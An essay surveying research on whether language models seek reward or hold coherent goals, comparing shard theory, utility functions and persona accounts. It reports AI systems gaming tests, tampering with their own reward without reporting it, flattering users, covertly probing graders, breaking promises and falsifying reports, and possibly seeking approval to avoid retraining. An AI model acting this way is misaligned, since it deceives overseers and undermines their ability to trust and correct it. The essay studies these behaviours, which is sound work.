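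Policy gradient training has produced a network that looks for reward. Turner's restriction to model-free methods therefore protects his claim less than it seems to, because a model-free method can train a network to do something more sophisticated internally. But we can't tell from the lever task whether the network values reward more than a task, since getting the reward is the whole task.

The recurrent network uses past rewards as information about which lever to pull. *Evidentialism about Reward* (de Font-Reaulx, 2026) suggests that reward signals in people and animals also work as information. They give the mind evidence about "basic value", the quantity it is trying to increase, much as light on the retina gives it evidence about distance. A rational agent of this kind wouldn't wirehead, because this would only create misleading evidence about what it wants. The theory depends on the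 signal being a fairly good guide to basic value. If basic value were healthy eating and the signal responded to sugar, the agent's estimates would never become accurate.

Critics also point out that language models know what reward is before reinforcement learning begins. In 2022 Turner asked why an agent early in training would think about reward any more than about the colour of the walls. He now accepts that this argument fails for language models, because reward can strengthen any thoughts a model already has about getting a high score. He also worries that models have read many stories about clever AIs that pursue reward, and may act the same way. He considers reward optimization more likely than he did in 2022, but still predicts that reinforcement learning won't produce it spontaneously.

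### Cheating on a test and valuing the score

By 2025 language models were cheating on programming tasks often enough that people asked Turner whether this refuted his view. He answered that the usual term, reward hacking, covers two behaviours. In specification gaming, a model finds an unintended way to score well, for example by hard-coding the answers a test checks instead of writing a program that computes them. In reward optimization, a model tries to raise the reward for its own sake, for example by overwriting the code that calculates it.

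Anthropic illustrated a similar contrast in 2024. One model praised a user's poem while its private reasoning showed that it thought the poem was bad. Another altered its own reward so that it always received a perfect score of 100, and didn't report this. But models that could alter their reward did so in only a tiny fraction of about 33,000 trials. Turner counts this as evidence for his view and says nearly all the cheating seen so far is specification gaming.

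His distinction is useful but narrower than his original definition. A model that reliably edits the tests instead of writing the program already seems to prefer reward without the task, whatever its motive. His current prediction would be refuted only if ordinary reinforcement learning produced a model that chose reward over the task more than 70 per cent of the time in varied settings and also tried to influence the reward signal itself. A model could care a lot about its grader, the process that scores its work, without ever trying to influence that signal.

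| What the agent pursues | The grader prefers a worse answer | The agent could secretly overwrite its score |
|---|---|---|
| The task | Gives the better answer | Leaves the score alone |
| The grader's approval | Gives the worse answer | Probably leaves the score alone |
| The reward signal | Gives the worse answer | Overwrites the score |

Recent incidents are hard to place in this table, because an agent that wanted approval and one that wanted the reward signal would both find it useful to know how they will be tested or graded. METR, an organization that evaluates AI systems, tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026 and found that it hid code in its early submissions to extract information about the tests it would face. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) reports that some versions of OpenAI's reasoning model o3, saved partway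 through training, often looked for the script that would grade them and read it.

A model's written reasoning is also inconclusive evidence of whether it seeks reward. If the reasoning includes doing something "to get higher reward", the model may value reward, but the phrase may also be a loose expression for doing well, or a repetition of text about AIs from its training data.

### Experiments that separate the task from the score

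*Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?* (2025) describes an experiment in which two small models, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, graded their own work on three tasks. When these grades determined the reward, the models gave themselves much higher grades without becoming more accurate, particularly on ambiguous tasks such as summarizing. When the grades no longer affected the reward, the models inflated them less, although they could still be overconfident.

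Turner's account predicts this result. Giving oneself a high grade is an action that the training rewarded every time, and a model could learn this habit without having reward as a goal. The experiment therefore shows that training can reward inaccurate grades, but not what goals the models had.

Several experiments use o3 at different stages of its training. OpenAI found that, as o3 and newer models went through reinforcement learning to improve their abilities, they reasoned more about how a scenario might be scored or monitored. This happened in ability tests, safety tests and games.

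*A Toy Environment For Exploring Reasoning About Reward* describes a simple test of whether o3 acts on such reasoning. The model receives a direct instruction and a conflicting hint that odd numbers earn reward. A version from late in this training followed the hint more often than an early version or the o3 that OpenAI released. It ignored the hint when the researchers relabelled the reward as a "cost" or "loss", so it wasn't just copying whatever stood out in the prompt. During training, the model became more likely to follow hints labelled "score" or "grade".

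The late version sometimes followed the hint even when the prompt said that doing so would be misaligned. A warning that humans would review its reasoning didn't stop it completely, and in some cases it concluded that the warning was a bluff. This is hard to explain as a misunderstanding of the instructions, but the model may have seen the situation as a puzzle and guessed that its developers wanted it to find the trick.

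### Changing what a model believes about its grader

In the most informative experiment so far, Højmark and colleagues changed a model's beliefs about the grader without mentioning those beliefs in the prompt. They chose this approach because models often recognize a stated preference as a test. One model said it should side with users because graders would reward it for doing so.

The researchers, from the AI safety organization Apollo Research and from OpenAI, wrote sets of about 4,600 fictional documents, including news articles and company memos. Some documents said that OpenAI's grader preferred one coding style, and others said that OpenAI's leadership preferred the opposite. They trained one copy of a model on these documents and a second copy on documents with the preferences swapped. Both copies then did the same coding tasks, and the researchers calculated

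gap = rate of the style when the grader wants it − rate of the style when the leadership wants it

A positive gap means the model follows the grader's preference over the other. The documents never described an AI following either preference, so the models had no example to imitate.

An earlier version of the experiment used only one authority at a time and failed. A model trained to please OpenAI's leadership read that European law required a certain style, concluded that the leadership must want to obey the law, and adopted the style. A model that cares about users could likewise treat a grader's preference as evidence of what users want, much as the agents in de Font-Reaulx's theory treat reward as evidence of value. Setting two authorities against each other makes this explanation less likely but doesn't rule it out, because a model might suspect that a company's grader reveals what its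 leadership really wants.

Højmark and colleagues tested the method on three models, which they had trained to please the grader, users and the leadership respectively. On short programming tasks, the method correctly identified whom each model was trying to please. On three other kinds of task, the model trained to please users slightly favoured the grader, perhaps because the original model already did.

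They then tested four versions of o3 from successive stages of training, none of which had received safety training. Averaged over 14 sets of coding tasks, the gap in the grader's favour grew during training, whether the grader was set against the users, the leadership or a fictional European law. Results changed little for conflicts that didn't involve the grader, so the models weren't just becoming more obedient to any authority in the documents.

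A second set of documents was about honesty. In this test, a model had to promise a supervisor that it wouldn't use an editing tool it needed to finish its task.

| Version of o3 | Broke the promise when the grader rewarded finishing the task | Broke the promise when the grader rewarded honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

In each case the documents said that OpenAI's leadership wanted the opposite. The late version's rate of 87 per cent was close to its rate before it read any documents, so learning that the grader rewarded finishing the task changed little. But learning that the grader rewarded honesty made the model keep nearly all its promises. A test in which models could falsify reports to a regulator gave a similar result.

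Training a model to cheat also made it more responsive to the grader. Redwood Research, another AI safety organization, had trained two models on programming tasks, and they learned to edit the tests. Højmark and colleagues had these models and the original versions choose between two ways of writing a list in code. The average gap in the grader's favour was 86 percentage points for the cheating version of gpt-oss-120b and 33 for the original. For Kimi K2.5, the figures were 15 and 2. The documents never mentioned editing tests, so the models had apparently learned something more general than one way to cheat.

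This complicates Turner's distinction. Exploiting a faulty test is still different from caring about the grader, but rewarding a model for exploiting tests seems to encourage it to care about the grader. The experiment doesn't show that the models valued the reward signal for its own sake, because none of the tasks measured whether they would tamper with it.

### One goal or a context-triggered one?

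Changing a model's beliefs about the grader is somewhat like devaluing a rat's food pellets. The task stays the same, but the model has learned that its usual action leads to a different result. A reflex to write code in a certain style wouldn't respond to that new belief, so at least part of the model's behaviour depends on what it expects the grader to reward. A utility function that assigns value to the grader's approval could explain the change in behaviour, and so could a shard that bids for plans the grader would like.

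Højmark and colleagues treat reward-seeking as a property of a model in a particular kind of situation. A model might try to satisfy users in ordinary conversation but reason about graders when a coding task resembles its training. Shard theory would predict this difference if the model had been rewarded differently in the two situations. In the o3 experiment, the gap clearly grew on short programming tasks and the promise test, but its growth was smaller and less certain on moral dilemmas and longer coding exercises.

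This variation isn't yet good evidence for a context-triggered shard. Models could usually state what the documents had taught them when asked directly, but they didn't always recall it during a task. A model with one fixed desire for approval would also seem inconsistent if it sometimes forgot what the grader wanted. To separate the two explanations, researchers would have to compare situations in which the model recalled the grader's preference equally well. The o3 results also come from a single training run, and the extra training on documents may have changed the models in ways the researchers didn't intend.

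The experiment also can't show why a model wants the grader's approval. It might want approval for its own sake, or it might be trying to avoid retraining so that it can pursue some other goal later. *11 open empirical problems in reward seeking*, a follow-up by members of the same team, considers the first explanation more likely for current models but accepts that the results fit both. It proposes changing the model's beliefs about how much power the grader has. A model that wants approval for its own sake should still try to please a grader that can't affect its future, while a model that wants approval only to avoid retraining should stop trying.

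Whichever motive is right, the follow-up predicts that reward-seeking will be hard to train away, because trainers can't reward a model for not trying to get reward. Whenever a model notices that the grader rewards something its developers don't want, and does it anyway, training strengthens that choice. Developers could fix the grader, or tell the model during training that they want whatever the grader rewards. With the second method, called inoculation prompting, the model can score well without disregarding its developers' wishes. The follow-up predicts that this would slow the growth of reward-seeking without stopping it, and that it might speed up that growth in tasks where the model hadn't noticed any conflict.

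## Evidence from large language models

In Pope and Turner's account, a baby learns to predict the world and collects rewards at the same time. A large language model mostly does these in sequence. In pre-training, its developers train it to predict the next word across an enormous amount of text. In post-training, they teach it to act as an assistant, partly by reinforcement. Shard theory is mainly about post-training, but most of the model's behaviour comes from pre-training.

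The two stages change the weights by similar rules. When the next word in a text is w, pre-training changes the weights by

Δθ = α · ∇ log π(w|text)

This is the litter robot's rule with a reward of 1, except that w is a word somebody else wrote rather than one the model tried. If each word's score is a weight, the rule raises the score of w by α(1 − π(w)), so if the model gave w a one-in-a-million chance, the score rises by almost the full step size. By contrast, the robot's score for pressing the button barely changed because it almost never tried pressing it. Text can therefore give a language model tendencies it would never have stumbled on by itself, and Turner's point about untried actions applies only to post-training.

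This makes it hard to say what a shard would be in a language model. Suppose a model becomes cautious and formal whenever its input looks like a contract. That is a learned influence with a clear trigger, but it may not come from reinforcement at all. Counting every predicted word as a reinforcement event would make everything the model has learned a shard, and the theory would no longer explain where shards come from. The term is more useful if it covers only tendencies that post-training created or strengthened. Shard theory then predicts that a model's behaviour in a new situation depends heavily on what its trainers rewarded in similar ones.

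### A ranking of 500 outcomes

In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) looked for utility functions in 23 language models. They wrote 500 short descriptions of possible events, such as "You receive a kayak" and "Global poverty rates decline by 10%", and asked each model which of two it would prefer. The model could answer only "A" or "B". Models don't always give the same answer, so the researchers presented each pair in both orders and usually asked each question ten times.

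They then fitted a random utility model, in which each outcome has an average utility μ and a spread σ:

P(x over y) = Φ[(μx − μy) / √(σx² + σy²)]

Φ converts zero into 50 per cent and large positive numbers into nearly 100 per cent. If two outcomes have averages 1 apart and each has a spread of 1, the model should choose the one with the higher average 76 per cent of the time.

These utilities also predicted choices that the researchers had left out of the fit, and did so more accurately for larger models. In the largest models, the chance that preferences among three outcomes formed a cycle, as in a money pump, was below 1 per cent. Larger models also valued gambles closer to their expected utility. On open questions, such as which painting to save from a fire, the largest models named the option with the highest fitted utility more than 60 per cent of the time.

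This is good evidence for a restricted utility account, since the researchers listed the outcomes beforehand and tested the function on new choices. But nearly all the questions had the same wording and came with no surrounding task. According to shard theory, priorities change with context, so a model could appear to have one fixed utility function because the context hardly changed.

One result fits the picture of a consistent agent less well. When Mazeika and colleagues offered GPT-4o $1,000 now or a larger sum later, its choices closely followed a hyperbolic discount curve, and the hyperbolic fit improved with model scale. The same kind of curve explained the earlier choice between $500 today and $505 tomorrow. An agent that discounts this way will sometimes abandon its own plans as a payment gets closer.

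The researchers also translated the questions into six other languages, added typing errors, relabelled the options and placed the questions after long software engineering logs. For GPT-4o and the smaller GPT-4o-mini, the utilities from the different versions were highly correlated. The software logs are the most relevant change, because a model whose priorities depended strongly on whether it was coding should have ranked the outcomes differently after reading them. However, the outcomes ranged from an asteroid impact to a free kayak, and a correlation across such a wide range can stay high even if many choices between similarly valued outcomes change.

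When a choice was close, the answer often depended on the order of the options. GPT-4o tended to pick "A" whichever outcome it stood for, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet tended to pick "B". Mazeika and colleagues interpret this as a way of expressing indifference, because averaging over both orders made the utilities fit the models' choices much better. But averaging would cancel out a habit of picking one letter whatever its cause, so the better fit doesn't show that the models were indifferent.

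### Changing the question

The best-known result in *Utility Engineering* is that GPT-4o seemed willing to trade about ten American lives for one Japanese life. In *Randomness, Not Representation*, Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025) asked the same model to compare lives in 11 countries on two scales. It favoured some countries on a four-point scale, which forced it to lean one way or the other, but chose "No preference" in every comparison on a five-point scale.

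It is hard to see why a model that valued some lives ten times as highly as others would always choose the neutral answer. A defender of the utility account could reply that the model also values what it says, and that post-training taught it to say that all lives are equal. The forced choices would then reveal how it ranks the lives, but it would give the neutral answer when it could because it ranks that statement above the others. A shard theorist could instead say that the neutral option triggers a trained tendency towards even-handedness. Either way, a forecaster can't tell from the ten-to-one ratio what GPT-4o would do when it is free to decline to choose.

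Khan and colleagues found similar instability when they asked five models 180 survey questions. Reversing the order of the possible answers, or asking for a number instead of words, often moved a model's answers by more than the typical difference between countries in human surveys.

In another experiment, the models compared cover letters that differed in cultural tone, such as individualist or collectivist. The models' preferences changed on some cultural dimensions when the prompt cast them as a hiring manager, a job applicant or a career coach. They changed most on long-term versus short-term orientation when the researchers asked for reasons before a rating. The role of career coach might reasonably change what counts as a good letter, but asking for reasons shouldn't, unless the first answer was careless or the reasoning itself becomes a context that affects the choice. Shard theory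 allows for the second possibility, but nobody used it to predict which dimensions would shift.

Later evidence is mixed. *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026) reports that models' economic choices depend on what a menu offers and not on its irrelevant features. It also reports that when a model was trained further to have a chosen tolerance for risk, its choices closely matched the target. Training can therefore produce behaviour that fits a specified utility function, at least over financial risks.

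*LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent* (Ford, Bahk and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models' numerical judgements were consistent with each other. If a model estimates that someone would pay $60 for a coat and $20 for a hat, it should also estimate that $40 would compensate that person for swapping the coat for the hat. The judgements departed from this rule too much for one utility function to summarize them faithfully. But the models were estimating another person's preferences, so they may have been bad at estimating and still had consistent preferences of their own.

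### One ordering or several

Chawla, Thompson and Young compared the two kinds of model most directly in *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026). They gave seven language models with publicly available weights every pairing of 50 items in four tasks. The language models judged which joke was funnier, which person a runaway car should hit, which American city had more people and which isotope had the longer half-life.

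The researchers first asked whether a single noisy ranking could explain the answers. If the noise is the same for every item, choices should obey a rule called strong stochastic transitivity. Under this rule, a model that picks A over B 70 per cent of the time, and B over C 80 per cent of the time, should pick A over C at least 80 per cent of the time. All seven models broke the rule by more than chance would explain, even when the wording and the order of the options stayed fixed.

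That doesn't by itself refute the random utility model in *Utility Engineering*, which gives each outcome its own spread. Suppose three outcomes have average utilities of 2, 1 and 0, and the third has a spread of 10 while the others have almost none. The first then beats the second nearly every time, the second beats the third 54 per cent of the time, and the first beats the third only 58 per cent of the time. This breaks the rule even though each outcome has a fixed average utility. Outright cycles are harder to explain. OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-20b usually chose to sacrifice a male athlete over a male executive, and the executive over an old woman, but the old woman over the athlete. No set of average utilities can produce that pattern in either version of the model.

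Chawla and colleagues suggest that each model contains several rankings, each consistent in itself. In their mixture model

P(i over j) = sum over rankings k of wₖ · [aₖ/2 + (1 − aₖ) · s(θᵢₖ − θⱼₖ)]

Here wₖ is the chance that ranking k is used, aₖ is the chance that the choice is random when ranking k is used, and θᵢₖ is the score of item i in ranking k. The function s converts a difference in scores into a probability. A mixture of rankings can produce cycles for the same reason that Alice, Bob and Carol's majority votes did.

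To check that the extra rankings weren't just fitting noise, the researchers hid a fifth of the pairs at a time and predicted them from the rest. The mixture did at least as well as a single ranking in most cases, with the biggest gains on half-lives and moral dilemmas. They also estimated how many rankings each model effectively used, giving less weight to rankings that rarely decided a choice. This number varied between models, as three examples illustrate.

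| Model | Moral dilemmas | Half-lives | Jokes | City populations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B | 1.93 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 1.00 | 1.00 | 3.12 | 1.00 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 3.86 | 1.99 | 2.00 | 2.18 |

The moral rankings fit shard theory better than the city rankings do. City populations are matters of fact, so several rankings of them can't be several sets of values. One model, DeepSeek-R1 14B, placed Denver third among the cities in two of its rankings and forty-first in its main one. Chawla and colleagues call this structured confusion, and some of the moral rankings might be confusion too. They also acknowledge that errors correlated across items could look like extra rankings.

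The mixture also lacks shard theory's triggers. It picks a ranking at random each time, even for identical prompts, much as the switching agent on Orseau and colleagues' grid changed its goal at random. The results count against a single utility function for most of these models, though one ranking was enough for Gemma 4 31B's moral choices. A shard model would still need to predict which prompts bring out which ranking.

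### From choosing to doing

A model's ranking of outcomes might not predict how it behaves when it has work to do. According to *Mind the Gap* (2026), researchers at first mostly asked models what they preferred, but have recently studied what models choose in detailed scenarios, because stated preferences often differ from behaviour in both people and language models. In two studies from 2026, researchers went further and gave models work to do.

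In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, Zhou and Ackerman (2026) first repeated the forced-choice method on seven models. The fitted utilities predicted 94 per cent of new choices on average. They then asked the models to write essays, grant abstracts, reports on technical failures and translations for an imaginary competition. The prompt said that if the piece won, a sponsor would pay for a particular outcome, such as saving a certain number of people from a fatal illness. The model had ranked this outcome high in one version and low in the other. Other language models judged the pieces without knowing which version each came from. The table includes three further comparisons and leaves out ties.

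| Difference between the two prompts | How often the judges preferred the first |
|---|---|
| High-ranked outcome or low-ranked outcome | 51.2% |
| Strong appeal for effort or no appeal | 76.8% |
| "World-class" writer or "skilled" writer | 61.2% |
| Harmful outcome or no outcome | 40.5% |

An appeal for effort improved the models' work, so they could clearly do better, but their work did not improve when outcomes they had ranked highly were at stake. Letting the models reason first made no difference on the essay task, and neither did larger gaps between the two outcomes' utilities. An agent that maximized the fitted utility function and believed the prompt should have tried harder when more was at stake. The models may not have believed in the sponsor, but then it is odd that harmful outcomes made their work worse.

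The pattern fits shard theory quite well. Zhou and Ackerman chose harmful outcomes that post-training had probably taught the models to avoid, and post-training also rewards following instructions. Harmful outcomes and instructions both affected the models' work, while a ranking with no obvious history of reward did not. This evidence is only suggestive, since the researchers didn't compare models before and after post-training. They also mention a study by Slama and colleagues, in which models' preferences matched their advice about donations and their pattern of refusals but had mixed or no effects on task performance.

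*AI Revealed Preferences* (Wang, Lobanova et al., 2026) tested 20 models by having them carry out the tasks they chose. When offered a short and a long version of the same task, models chose the short one more often for tedious work, such as sorting words alphabetically, than for creative work, such as inventing metaphors. This difference was larger in more capable models. Models also avoided questions whose honest answer the user wouldn't want to hear. Cycles in preferences were rarer in more capable models.

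These findings support the idea that models have a stable ranking of tasks, and some are hard for shard theory to explain. As Wang and colleagues point out, training often rewards models for doing tedious work, so one might expect models to like it. A shard theorist can answer that training rewards a model for doing a tedious job when told to, and rarely lets it choose between a long job and a short one. Pre-training offers a simpler explanation, since people rarely write with enthusiasm about tasks like sorting long lists.

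Pre-training may also explain the models' strongest preference, which was for "leisure" questions. The researchers created these by working backwards from what models write when they can write anything, so the models were choosing prompts that called for the text they were most likely to produce.

These experiments don't show what a model would pursue over hours of work. Zhou and Ackerman used short writing tasks. Wang and colleagues offered realistic professional jobs but stopped each model after 300 tokens, roughly 200 words. The models didn't know about the limit, so their choices were real, but the experiment couldn't show whether a model would drop a job it disliked or do it badly.

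### Real conversations and narrow training

*Values in the Wild* (Huang, Durmus et al., 2025) studied the values that language models express in real conversations and arranged them in a hierarchy. Such conversations are closer to ordinary use than a choice between a kayak and a carbon tax. But it is hard to use them to distinguish the two accounts, because users who ask for different things give a model different reasons to act. A doctor may stress honesty with one patient and comfort with another while caring about the same things. To detect a change in priorities, a researcher has to keep the request the same and vary something that shouldn't matter, as Khan and colleagues tried to do with the cover letters.

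Experiments with further training provide a more controlled test. In 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues reported that training a model on one narrow task can make it misbehave much more broadly. *Anthropic Proposes Persona Selection Model to Explain AI Assistant Behavior* (2026) describes a case in which training on harmful code led to malicious behaviour, but not when the training prompts explicitly asked for harmful code. *The Persona Selection Model* (Anthropic, 2026) says that training Claude to cheat on coding tasks also produced impulses to sabotage and a desire for world domination.

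The harmful code was much the same whether or not the prompt asked for it, so the context in which the model learned to write it must have affected what else it learned. Shard theory predicts this because training strengthens a response to a situation, and "write harmful code when asked" is a different response from "write harmful code". Inoculation prompting, described earlier, relies on the same effect.

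Shard theory has more trouble explaining why the misbehaviour spread to subjects unrelated to code. Some spread is unsurprising, because real networks share weights between situations. But the theory doesn't explain why cheating at programming would lead to a wish for world domination rather than, for example, a preference for short answers.

### Is the assistant a character?

*The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) offers an explanation. It proposes that a language model learns to simulate many characters in pre-training, because predicting what people write requires some idea of who is writing. Post-training then brings out and refines one of these characters, the Assistant. A forum version, *the persona selection model*, compares the network to an actor or author with a huge repertoire. On this view, a model that learns to cheat without being asked also learns that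 it is playing the sort of character who cheats. Such characters tend to have other vices in the text the model has read, so it takes on those vices too. If the user asked for the harmful code, writing it suggests only that the character is obedient.

It is better to treat a character as a ready-made bundle of tendencies than as a shard or a utility function. A context or a course of training can bring out the whole bundle. Unlike a shard, a character originates in prediction, and its traits come as a set. The baby's juice shard can grow stronger without making her any more or less kind. A character isn't a utility function either, though one might describe some characters well. A miser's choices, for example, could fit a simple function of money.

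This helps reconcile some of the earlier results. If post-training has settled on one stable character, that character's choices could fit one ranking, as Gemma 4 31B's did for moral dilemmas. The choices could look like a mixture if the model can still easily switch between several characters. Playing a better writer would also explain why the model's writing improved when a prompt said "world-class" instead of "skilled". The essay *llms roleplay characters* claims that most companies other than Anthropic have put almost no effort into making the Assistant a consistent character, which would leave the model to infer what sort of person behaves as its trainers require.

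The persona account needs restrictions as much as its rivals do, because for almost any behaviour there is a character in some book who would do it. To predict a model's behaviour with this account, a researcher has to name the character first. A useful experiment would test whether rewarding a model for one habit also strengthens another, using one pair of habits that usually go together in people and one pair that don't. If the effect appeared only in the first pair, it would favour the persona account over the view that shards grow separately.

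### Systematic and inconsistent errors

All these accounts look for some order in what models do. The physicist and AI researcher Jascha Sohl-Dickstein suggested in 2023 that more intelligent systems might instead become more of a "hot mess", whose behaviour no single goal describes well. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, tested this idea by splitting models' errors into two parts:

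error = bias² + variance

Bias is how far the average answer is from the right one, and variance is how much the answers differ from each other. If the right answer is 10 and one model always outputs 14, its bias² is 16 and its variance is 0. If another outputs 6 half the time and 14 the other half, its average is right, so its bias is 0 and its variance is 16. The researchers define error-incoherence as variance divided by total error, which gives 0 for the first model and 1 for the second.

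They gave models science and general knowledge questions, programming problems and questions about AI safety, usually at least 30 times each. Errors became more incoherent as the models reasoned for longer or took more actions. Harder questions take longer, but difficulty doesn't fully explain the result. When the researchers split the answers to each science question by length of reasoning, those with longer reasoning were more incoherent but were correct about as often.

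The effect of model size depended on the task. In the Qwen3 family, larger models made fewer mistakes overall. Their remaining mistakes were more consistent on easy questions and less consistent on the hardest ones, though the second trend was noisy. The researchers also trained small networks to imitate a program that steps towards the lowest point of a mathematical surface. As these networks grew, their bias shrank much faster than their variance, so they seem to have learned the right target before they learned to reach it reliably.

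Error-incoherence can rise even when a model improves. If bias² falls from 8 to 1 and variance falls from 2 to 1, error-incoherence rises from 20 to 50 per cent. Averaging several answers divides the variance by roughly the number of answers, but Hägele and colleagues point out that an agent acting in the world often can't go back and try again.

These results are evidence against current models being flawless maximizers, but they don't favour shard theory. Shard theory predicts that behaviour will differ between contexts, whereas this measure mostly records differences between attempts at the same question. An agent whose shards always responded the same way to their triggers would have an error-incoherence of zero. Shards may still contribute to these differences, because a model's own reasoning becomes part of its context. A chance remark early on could activate one shard instead of another,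 and longer reasoning gives this more chances to happen. Researchers could test the idea by copying the same remark into many attempts and checking whether the answers then agreed.

Hägele and colleagues expect future failures to look more like industrial accidents than like the steady pursuit of a wrong goal. But most of their tasks had a clear right answer, and they believe the training objectives for these tasks were not meaningfully wrong. They worry that bias would dominate as models improve if trainers reward the wrong thing. The late version of o3 described earlier may be an example, since whether it kept its promise depended largely on what it had learned about the grader.

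## Whether shards give way to one coherent goal

An agent that wants keys in blue rooms and coins in red ones, like the one proposed earlier as a test of planning, will waste some of what it collects. Suppose that in a blue room it will pay up to six coins for a key, and in a red room it will sell a key for anything over one coin. If it buys a key for five coins in a blue room and sells it for two in the red room next door, it ends up with as many keys as it started with and three fewer coins.

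Any single exchange rate would prevent this loss, because the agent would then refuse at least one of the two trades. At three coins per key it would refuse both, which would leave the shard that favours coins better off and the shard that favours keys no worse off. Turner gives a similar example of someone who cares about dogs and diamonds. If thoughts of dogs keep distracting her at work, she ends up with less of both, so both shards have a reason to stop the daydreaming.

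### How a planning shard could take over

Shards have a reason to cooperate, since it avoids waste, but Chan's fifth thesis describes a more competitive route to a single goal. He calls a shard agentic if it has a specific goal and works towards it strategically in every context. Other shards may be little more than reflexes. An agentic health shard keeps the shopper out of the sweets aisle, and an agentic work shard keeps a student away from video games. The sweet shard then never gets to act, so reward never strengthens it, while the health shard keeps earning reward for the plans it supports.

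Chan illustrates this with a toy case. Each shard has one number, called a logit, and the agent follows a shard's advice with probability

P(follow shard i) = exp(zᵢ) / (exp(z₁) + exp(z₂) + … + exp(zₙ))

where z is the logit. He gives no figures, so suppose there are two shards. The reflex shard's logit stays at 2, and the agentic shard's logit starts at 0 and rises by 1 in each round of training.

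| Rounds of training | Agentic shard's logit | Reflex shard's logit | Decisions that follow the reflex shard |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 2 | 88% |
| 2 | 2 | 2 | 50% |
| 4 | 4 | 2 | 12% |
| 6 | 6 | 2 | 1.8% |
| 10 | 10 | 2 | 0.03% |

The reflex shard never gets weaker, yet it loses almost all its influence.

The steady rise may overstate how fast the agentic shard takes over. Under the rule that trained the litter robot, the more probable a choice already is, the less a reward strengthens it. If the agentic shard's logit grew by that rule, with a step size of 1 and a reward of 1 every round, the reflex shard would still decide about 1 per cent of cases after 100 rounds and 0.1 per cent after 1,000.

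It may also be wrong to assume that the other logit stays fixed. *ML Interpretation Shard Theory* (2022) describes an alternative in which each reward slightly changes the whole network, and so changes the probability of every option. Rewarding the health shard could then strengthen or weaken the sweet shard as a side effect. Evidence about how separable circuits are was mixed at the time, but Chris Olah's work on image-recognition networks suggested that they are closer to one big circuit than separate shards.

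A bigger problem is that the toy case gives each shard one logit for all contexts, although shards are supposed to depend on context. The shopper's health shard is rewarded mostly at home, while she plans. If this strengthens it only at home, she will plan her detours more reliably but still have a 75 per cent chance of choosing sweets when she is in the aisle. Avoiding a trigger keeps the shard it activates from being unlearned. Bouton's rats had the same kind of dormant habit.

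Chan suggests that regularization, which penalizes unnecessary complexity in a network, may remove unused circuits. A common form shrinks every weight slightly at each training step. If each step shrinks the weights by 1 per cent, a weight that training does not otherwise change falls to 37 per cent of its original size after 100 steps. But a circuit will fade this way only if its weights aren't useful for anything else, and only while training continues.

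Even if the shards that plan completely overrode the reflexive ones, more than one goal might remain. The health shard and the work shard can both plan, and neither can keep the other inactive simply by avoiding a shop or a games console. Chan expects agents to become more agentic as they become more coherent, but he isn't sure whether some shards will take control or shards will merge.

### A pressure towards coherence

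Grace describes three ways incoherence could lead to change. An agent may notice that its preferences conflict and revise them. Its designers, or a selection process that rewards success, may make it more coherent. The agent may also lose out to more coherent competitors.

Her example is an assistant program that buys its user a gym membership for $5 a week, upgrades to a $7 membership that adds morning classes, and then accepts a $1 discount for using the gym only in the evenings. The user now pays $6 for a membership they can't use in the mornings. If the program actually works by weighing gym access against money, and weighs them differently each time, it has a reason to change, even though an observer could always say that it wanted exactly this sequence of purchases.

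Grace therefore thinks the pressure depends on what happens inside an agent. She compares this to two parked cars, each with a couple inside. One couple is happy to sit there, while the other can't agree whether to climb a mountain or swim in the sea. Neither car is moving, but the second will probably drive off once its passengers agree.

She expects an agent that becomes more coherent to resemble its earlier self, but with less internal conflict. If it used to accept any price between 10 and 15 blue balls for a red one, it might settle on 12, but it is unlikely to acquire an unrelated goal. It should also pursue its goals more forcefully, because it no longer undoes its own work. A company that keeps switching between three chief executives with different plans makes less progress than it would under any one of them.

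On the other hand, an agent that values red balls at 15 blue ones on Tuesdays and 10 on other days isn't necessarily incoherent, since it may care about Tuesdays. Likewise, if the agent with the keys wants keys while it is in blue rooms and coins while it is in red ones, three coins may be a fair price for having had a key in the blue room. It is under pressure to change only if, when it buys the key, it also cares about what it will do with the key in the next room. Shard theory leaves open which case is typical.

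Grace doesn't claim that advanced AI will end up coherent, because nobody knows how strong the pressure towards coherence is. Hundreds of thousands of years haven't been enough to make people coherent. She mentions the Allais paradox, in which many people prefer a certain $1 million to a gamble with an 89 per cent chance of $1 million, a 10 per cent chance of $5 million and a 1 per cent chance of nothing. The same people prefer a 10 per cent chance of $5 million to an 11 per cent chance of $1 million. Removing an 89 per cent chance of $1 million from both options in the first choice gives the second, so the two preferences together violate the independence axiom. The pressure may also have nothing to act on in a system that only has habits, although its makers might still want to correct those habits.

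### Turning shards into explicit values

In *Broad picture of human values*, Thane Ruthenis proposes a way for an agent to build consistent goals out of shards. Ruthenis starts from how quickly an argument can change what people do, which the basic theory struggles to explain. Someone who has given to local charities since childhood may read about utilitarianism, the view that one should maximise overall well-being, and start sending the money elsewhere. Under the basic theory, the new utilitarian shard should be too weak to outbid one that is decades old. People can also act against most of their habits when they have to. A prisoner in a totalitarian state can work out what values the authorities want to see and display them, without having a shard for each one.

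Ruthenis concludes that people have a planner, which looks for plans that satisfy their shards as a whole, giving more weight to the stronger ones. The planner could be a separate mechanism that learns from the shards' votes on its suggestions, a group of shards that specialize in planning, or something in between.

The planner can't simply add up the shards' preferences, because many shards don't contain any. A reflex links a trigger to a response but doesn't specify what would be good in other situations. The planner must first turn the reflex into a preference that applies more widely, which Ruthenis calls compiling. This is straightforward for someone who likes winning and sits down to play chess, since winning at chess means checkmating the opponent's king. It is harder for someone who panics at the sight of spiders. She could treat the fear as a value and conclude that she dislikes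 spiders, or treat it as a nuisance and see a therapist to get rid of it. Likewise, a person brought up to follow strict moral rules could come to value the rules themselves, or decide that they were only a way of making people happy.

A shard theorist could explain the change in charitable giving without a separate planner. The argument for utilitarianism may activate old, strong shards, such as those for relieving suffering or being consistent, and these may outweigh the shard for local giving. This explanation is plausible, but the theorist would have to specify the shards in advance to predict who will find the argument convincing.

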